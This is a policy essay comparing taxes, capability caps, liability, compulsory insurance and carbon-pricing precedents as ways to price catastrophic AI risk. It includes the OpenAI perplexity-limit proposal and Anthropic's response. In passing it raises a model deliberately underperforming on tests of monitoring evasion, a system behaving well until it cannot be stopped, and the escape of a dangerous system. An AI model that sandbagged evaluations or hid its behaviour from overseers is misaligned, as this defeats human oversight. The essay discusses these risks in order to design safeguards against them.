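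OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting capability more directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance each time has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's pretraining loss. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear as log-perplexity on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't cross each limit until people had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

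Eight days later, on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI supported such limits and said moving past each one should require proof of adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they didn't specify in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

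A clear advantage of perplexity over FLOP is that it stays the same when a better algorithm produces the same model with less compute. But perplexity is harder to compare between companies, because it depends on how each model splits words into tokens. Suppose two models both give the next word a one-in-four chance. One reads the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a one-in-two chance, and has a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy to adjust for.

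A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have restrained very little of it.

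Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details of the reply.

- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit would stop it first, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability and GPT-4.5 scores only 137.
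- A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories could use the time before the next limit to find better training methods.

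Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are better signs of danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure, and a model might deliberately do badly on tests of evasion. So a cap on capability avoids having to set a price, but finding something to measure is about as hard as it is for a tax. Each company would also have a reason to prefer the measure that suits its own models, because the limit they agreed on would apply to both.

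### Damages for near misses

Liability doesn't require anyone to choose a tax base, because the court looks at what a developer's system did. But liability normally works badly for catastrophes, because the developer can't pay for the damage. To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award very large punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic.

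In the earlier example, the careless developer's run carried $6.5 billion of expected harm from a $5 trillion disaster, and the developer had a 20% chance of a serious warning incident within five years. Suppose a court awarded $32.5 billion whenever such an incident happened, an amount that a company worth a trillion dollars could pay. The careless developer's expected payment would be 20% of that, or $6.5 billion. The careful developer has a 2% chance of an incident, so it would expect to pay $0.65 billion. Precautions would cost $2 billion and reduce the expected payment by $5.85 billion.

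The court would have to estimate how close the incident came to disaster. A tax authority needs much the same estimate, but the court could use the facts of an actual failure. American courts would also have trouble awarding $32.5 billion in punitive damages, because the Supreme Court has said that such damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. If the incident did $100 million of damage, the award would be 325 times that. The plan would therefore probably need new legislation, and it might still face a constitutional challenge.

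Weil's approach depends on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first, such as an agent breaking into a company's servers. A system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would give no such warning. As with deposits, developers would also have a reason to hide incidents.

### Liability shared among developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay the damages that the responsible company can't. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its compute, parameter count and AI revenue. American insurers already do something similar through state guaranty associations, which pay customers' claims when an insurer fails.

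Suppose the careless developer in the same example is worth $1 trillion. Precautions would cut its chance of causing the disaster from 13 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but they would save its owners at most $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion they cost. If five other developers split the remaining $4 trillion equally, the same precautions would save each of them $0.96 billion, so one of them could pay the $0.8 billion shortfall and still gain. The other developers could also set common safety standards or refuse to share research with the careless one, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to allow such agreements.

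The obvious objection is moral hazard, or taking more risk because somebody else will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company use up everything it has before the others pay anything. But the government might want to keep that company running, for example if its engineers were best able to repair the damage. In that case, the law could make the others pay sooner and treat their payments as loans.

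A more basic weakness of this plan is that an AI catastrophe would probably destroy the value of every AI company at the same time, whereas when one insurer fails, the others usually stay solvent. The other five companies might be unable to find $800 billion each just when the victims needed it. The companies also can't easily monitor each other, because evidence of carelessness is often a trade secret. And if each company's share depends on its compute, the scheme works partly like a compute tax that companies pay only after a disaster.

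### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces a developer's possible payment after a disaster with regular premiums before it. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to charge careless developers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. It is unclear whether insurers can price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Nuclear power is the best precedent. Private insurers at first did not cover nuclear plants, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to create a market. A single company, American Nuclear Insurers, now sells the liability cover that the law requires. Accidents are too rare for it to rely on past losses, so its engineers study how accidents could happen. They inspect each plant regularly and give it an engineering rating, which raises or lowers its premium (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*).

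US nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country owes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Friedman proposes a larger version of this shared liability. The US system has never faced a very large claim. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the experience is better evidence that they can inspect plants than that they can price a catastrophe.

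Trout compares nuclear insurance with cover for cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, and concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have thought of them, even with little data. They do badly with dangers nobody has considered. Insurers raised prices or withdrew after ruinous losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long closures during Covid-19. Experts have already described many kinds of AI catastrophe, so insurers may be able to price at least some of them fairly well.

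The paper recommends a law requiring a few major developers to carry high coverage for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Such an insurer could share safety research without helping a competitor. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would still bear the risk. A law that covered many companies for only about $100 million each would be worse, because competing insurers might charge too little in order to win customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though that company didn't fund the research.

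Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Trout expects that any insurer willing to cover AI catastrophes would charge more than 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 10%, $10 billion of cover would cost a developer $1 billion a year.

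The policy limit is a bigger obstacle to replacing a tax with premiums. Suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover, a hundred times the nuclear figure. The careless developer has a 13 in 10,000 chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, so its expected claim on that cover is $65 million, compared with $5 million for the careful developer. Precautions therefore save only $60 million in premiums, or 1% of the expected harm they prevent. The proposal to make laboratories insure dangerous pathogen research had the same gap above its liability cap. An insurer also has no reason to charge for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

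A government could fill the gap with a tax equal to the damage above the limit multiplied by the insurer's estimate of the probability. In this example the tax would be close to $6.5 billion. The insurer would already have done the hard part, which is estimating the probability, but its estimate would be only as good as its understanding of events that cause far more damage than it would have to pay for.

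Trout sharply criticizes funds that collect a fixed charge and compensate victims after an accident, such as the American oil spill fund and its tax on each barrel. Companies pay the same whether or not they are careful, so the fund does nothing to prevent spills and is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A flat compute tax that paid into a compensation fund would have the same fault, though it would also discourage compute use.

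### The four approaches compared

Tests before release, or limited release followed by approval, could accompany any of these policies.

| | Tax | Cap | Liability | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The expected harm from one more unit | The amount of compute or capability that is too dangerous | Who caused the harm and how large it was, plus how close a near miss came to disaster | Each developer's chance of an accident, and its cost up to the policy limit |
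| Who bears an error | The public if the rate is too low, developers and customers if it is too high | The public if the cap is too loose, developers and customers if it is too tight | Victims if the developer is too optimistic or can't pay, other developers if they share the liability | The insurer up to the limit, the public above it |
| Reward for precautions | None from a flat rate, but a large one if the rate follows danger | None from a plain cap, but some if permits depend on risk | Large if the developer expects to be sued and can pay | Real but small, because premiums reflect only the insured part of the harm |
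| A disaster that leaves nobody to sue | The developer has paid in advance, so the tax can still deter it | The cap applies in advance, so it can still prevent the run | No deterrent, apart from damages for earlier near misses | Inspections may help, but premiums leave out the uninsured harm |

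## What carbon pricing shows

Governments have taxed carbon dioxide and capped it with tradable permits, starting with Finland's tax in 1990. No other corrective price covers as much of the world economy. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which apply to just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions. The average price has doubled in ten years to nearly $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

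The average price on priced emissions is about 11% of the estimated harm, which the Biden administration put at $190 a tonne, according to the journalist Lisa Friedman. The other 71% of emissions have no direct price, so the average across all emissions is about $6. Even in Europe and Central Asia, where H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* puts the average at $68, the price is only a little over a third of the estimated harm.

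### The effect on emissions

To measure the effect of a carbon price, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. Europe's emissions market is well suited to this because it leaves out smaller plants. Since 2005, power stations and factories in the market have had to hand in a permit for each tonne they emit. The threshold for plants with boilers or furnaces is 20 megawatts, so a company with one 25-megawatt plant and one 5-megawatt plant has to take part, while a company with two 15-megawatt plants doesn't.

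*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares 149 French manufacturers in the carbon market with similar ones outside it. If a regulated company's emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 80 while those of its match fall from 100 to 95, the researchers attribute 15 tonnes of the drop to the market. On average, the market cut regulated companies' emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012. The researchers found no detectable loss of output or jobs, and no sign that the companies had started buying carbon-heavy parts from abroad. The companies cut emissions by investing in equipment that emitted less for the same production.

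Results from other countries are more mixed. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) found that the system cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 at plants in four countries, with no significant effect on profits or employment. But Colmer and colleagues cite a study of German manufacturers that found no reduction. The OECD's *What are the economic and environmental effects of the European Union emissions trading scheme* (2023) warns that permits cost only about €20 in those years and companies got many of them free, so the results may not hold at prices near €80.

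These estimates are much smaller than the 47% fall in covered emissions that Christoph mentions in proposing compute permits. The larger figure includes the effects of recession, wind and solar subsidies, and everything else that affected emissions after 2005. It also covers later years with higher permit prices, so the market may have caused a larger reduction than the early studies found, but not the whole fall.

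*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and markets. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4% compared with what they would otherwise have been. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Among the estimates based on enough data to be reliable, about 30% of the total, the average reduction was 6.8%.

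The size of the price did not explain which policies worked best.

| Policy | Average price during the studies | Estimated cut, before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US power plants | $3 | 21% |
| Chinese regional pilot markets | Under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia's tax | $18 | 5.4% |
| European market | $20 | 7.3% |

Cheap shale gas became available just as the northeastern states began charging their power plants for carbon, so switching from coal cost little. Chinese companies also had cheaper ways to cut emissions than European ones, and in Guangdong the new market seems to have worked partly as a signal that the government was serious. A low levy on AI might have some effect as a signal too. But the table can't be used to choose a rate, because how companies respond to a price depends on what alternatives they have.

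According to Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, studies of fuel find that a 1% rise in price cuts use by between 0.31% and 0.85% in the long run if other things stay the same. If AI developers responded as fuel buyers do, a levy that doubled the price of compute would eventually cut its use by between 19% and 45%, but nobody knows whether they would. Evidence about very high carbon prices is also limited, since fewer than ten of the studies cover policies with an average price above $30.

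### The effect on invention

A carbon price should also encourage companies to invent cleaner technology. The share of European patents that protect low-carbon technology doubled from 2% to 4% after the EU carbon market opened. LSE's *Has the EU ETS induced low-carbon innovation?* reports, from a comparison of nearly 3,500 companies, that the market increased patenting, but at too few companies to explain the doubling. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016) estimates that the market increased low-carbon patenting by up to 10% at regulated companies and by nearly 1% across Europe. Rising oil prices may explain some of the rest.

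Expected prices also seem to matter. CSIRO's *Does a carbon price incentivise the development of low emission technologies?* reports that when companies expect the carbon price to be $1 higher, there are 1.4% more low-carbon patents two years later. The response may build slowly and spread beyond the companies that pay. A 2026 study by CIRCLE, a Swedish research centre, found more environmental innovation in regions with more exposure to the European carbon market, especially over longer periods. It also found some additional innovation in those regions' neighbours and trading partners.

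Subsidies may do more than carbon pricing to encourage green innovation. *Innovation under dual policies* (Coria and Jaraitė, 2026) found that Swedish companies with research subsidies produced more green patents, and that subsidized companies that were also in the carbon market did no better than companies with subsidies alone. This gives some support to funding AI safety research directly instead of expecting a levy to produce it.

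### The social cost of carbon

The $190 figure is an estimate of the social cost of carbon, the marginal external cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists project population, income and emissions far into the future, then use a climate model to estimate how much warming one extra tonne adds. They convert that warming into losses, such as poorer harvests, storm damage and higher air conditioning bills. Finally, they reduce each future loss to its value today and add them up.

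The last step depends on the discount rate. At 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as $1.15.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how the official US value has changed. The figures are in different years' dollars, and all but the 2019 figure are for a tonne emitted in 2030.

| Year | Administration | Harm counted | Discount rate | Value per tonne |
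|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 |
| 2019 | Trump | United States only | 7% to 3% | $1 to $8 |
| 2021 | Biden | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 |
| 2023 | Biden | Worldwide | 2.5% to 1.5% | $140 to $380 |
| 2025 | Trump | None | None | No official value |

Better science explains some of these changes. Between 2021 and 2023, new research and methods raised the value from $89 to $140 at a 2.5% discount rate. Lowering that rate to 1.5% raises the value much more, from $140 to $380. The drop in 2019 came from leaving out harm to other countries and allowing a 7% rate. Climate measurements can't settle how much an American government should care about Bangladesh or the year 2150, though economists can study how people trade the present against the future.

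In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the estimates. That May, the acting head of the White House regulatory office told agencies not to put a dollar value on climate harm, even where a court requires them to count emissions, because the uncertainties "are too great" (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for its limits on car emissions. The agency expects ending those limits to save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that it will cost them more than $700 billion over 25 years.

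Some supporters of climate policy don't want the government to bring back the social cost of carbon. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimate argues that the models can produce almost any value if the user swaps one reasonable assumption for another. The models also leave out effects that nobody can estimate credibly, such as migration and war. But the economist adds that "unquantifiable does not mean small", and notes that governments work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without a precise estimate of what a nuclear war would cost.

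An official figure for AI risk would be easier to attack than the one for carbon. Physicists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and calculate how much warming a tonne causes, but nobody can calculate how much risk a FLOP adds. The carbon figure omits effects that nobody can estimate, and such effects make up most of the harm from catastrophic AI risk. A new administration could also cut the figure without disputing any evidence about AI. Counting only American deaths would reduce a levy for the risk of extinction by a factor of about 24, because the United States has 340 million of the world's eight billion people.

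A legislature could avoid some of this by writing the rate into law, as Sweden does with its carbon tax, so that no agency had to defend an estimate in court. The rate would then depend on what legislators could agree on and, judging by carbon prices, would usually be well below the harm.

### Repeals and rebates

Australia began charging power stations and large industrial companies for their carbon emissions in 2012, at A$23 a tonne. The government spent more than half of the revenue on tax cuts and benefits for households. But the opposition blamed the tax for high electricity bills, won the 2013 election on a promise to "axe the tax", and repealed it in July 2014.

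Canada returned the money more directly. Its federal fuel charge started in 2019 and had reached C$80 a tonne by 2024, about 18 cents on a litre of petrol. Most of the revenue went back to households in quarterly bank deposits, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. Drivers saw the charge more often than the rebate, because they paid it whenever they filled the tank. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in surveys that many Canadians didn't know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling people the true amount did little to increase support for the charge, and may have reduced support among Conservative voters.

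Prime Minister Mark Carney ended Canada's consumer carbon charge in April 2025 but kept the price on large industrial emitters. According to H2 Bulletin, global carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, largely because of this repeal. But repeal isn't inevitable. Sweden's much higher tax has survived since 1991, with reduced rates for industry for much of that time, and the European carbon market has lasted since 2005.

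Europe kept companies' support partly by giving them free permits. A factory with 90 free permits that emits 100 tonnes buys only ten more, but it still saves the full price of a permit if it emits one tonne less. An AI levy could likewise exempt some of each developer's compute without weakening the charge on additional compute. The exempt amount would have to be fixed in advance, or developers would train more to earn a larger exemption.

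A levy on frontier training would appear on few voters' bills, so it should be more durable than a charge on petrol. But the companies paying it would have a strong reason to fight it. A developer that owed $3.5 billion for its next run would gain, on average, by spending $100 million on lobbying if that raised the chance of repeal by three percentage points.

A rebate might win public support, but it would be small, and it would shrink if the tax worked. Taxing ten training runs at $3.5 billion each would fund a rebate of about $100 for every American. If the tax led developers to drop eight of those runs, the rebate would fall to about $20.

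Repealing an AI levy would also undo more of its benefit than repealing Australia's carbon tax did. Australia's tax reduced carbon dioxide emissions for two years, and efficient equipment that companies had bought would keep working afterwards. If an AI levy delayed a dangerous training run by two years and the government then repealed the levy, the developer could go ahead with the same run. The levy would have helped only if people had used the delay to make the run safer.

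### Where compute is easier to tax

Compute has some practical advantages over carbon as a tax base. The European carbon market covers more than 12,000 plants, while only a handful of developers train frontier models. Before 2005 most European countries didn't collect companies' emissions data, and Colmer and colleagues had to reconstruct French emissions from records of fuel use. Christoph notes that cloud companies already record and bill chip use by the hour. The chips come from a few factories, whereas fuel comes from thousands of mines and wells.

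So a government could probably start an AI levy faster than Europe started its carbon market, which took five years from the first consultation paper to the first trade. These points favour designing the tax as a charge on compute at large data centers, but they don't make a tax a better choice than a cap or a licence, because those would use the same records.

### Where the comparison fails

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm whether it comes from a Polish power station or a French paper mill, and Europe can let one company sell its permit to another. If an AI regulator allowed the same trade, the careful developer in the earlier example, whose run carries $0.5 billion of expected harm, could sell its permits to the careless one, whose run of the same size carries $6.5 billion. Total compute wouldn't change, but the expected harm from that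 compute would be 13 times as large. A flat tax has the same problem whenever the careless developer is willing to pay more for chips. This weakens the case for a compute tax considerably, because fixing the problem requires assessing how dangerous each developer is, which a carbon tax doesn't require.

The small number of developers also removes one of the main reasons for using a price. Officials can't learn the cheapest way to cut emissions at each of 12,000 plants, so they set a price and let each owner decide. But officials could inspect each frontier developer. This strengthens the case for direct rules, although a tax can still reward a developer for doing more than the rules require.

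It would be hard to find out whether the levy worked. The French study compared 149 regulated companies with similar companies that paid nothing, but there would be no similar untaxed company to compare with OpenAI. Officials could see whether training slowed, but they couldn't easily separate the effect of the tax from that of a chip shortage or a change of strategy. They would also have no measurements of catastrophic risk. A government that planned to adjust the rate by trial and error should therefore expect very little feedback.

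Mistakes in a carbon price are also easier to correct than mistakes in an AI levy. European governments issued too many permits for 2005–2007, and by the end of 2007 those permits were almost worthless. Companies emitted more than they should have, but climate damage builds up over decades, so tighter caps later could make up for much of the excess. Raising an AI levy later cannot undo the escape of a dangerous system, so a tax meant to address that danger also needs a firm limit on the riskiest runs. Misuse that does damage steadily, such as ordinary cybercrime, is more like carbon, and a price alone could work better there.

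The biggest practical difference between taxing carbon and taxing AI may be that carbon emitters have cleaner alternatives. A power company can replace coal with gas or wind and sell the same electricity, and French manufacturers cut emissions without a detectable loss of output because they could buy better equipment. Nobody has an equally capable AI system that is known to be safe. Some customers could use a narrow program, such as one that only predicts protein shapes, but that doesn't replace a general agent. An AI levy would therefore reduce risk mainly by reducing the amount or capability of AI, and governments shouldn't expect it to be as cheap as Europe's carbon market was. The tax could still be justified, because it may be worth doing less of a harmful activity even when it has no clean substitute.

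A compute levy's effect on invention could even be harmful because, unlike a carbon price, it encourages methods that spread dangerous abilities. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports encouraged such methods at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models activate only some of their parts for each token and compress what they store in memory. These models came close to the best at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi welcome such gains because they want AI to be cheaper and less polluting, but under a risk levy the same gains could spread dangerous abilities. The tax would therefore need a different base or a rate that rises with capability, and the case for it is weaker if officials can't measure capability well enough.

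Christoph concludes from carbon markets and banking that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That is reasonable for carbon, because a price at a ninth of the right level still prevents some emissions, and studies of leakage mostly suggest that increases abroad offset only a small part of the reduction. The same confidence isn't justified for compute, because a low price could be worse than none if a flat levy led developers to cut safety tests or move training to a less careful country.
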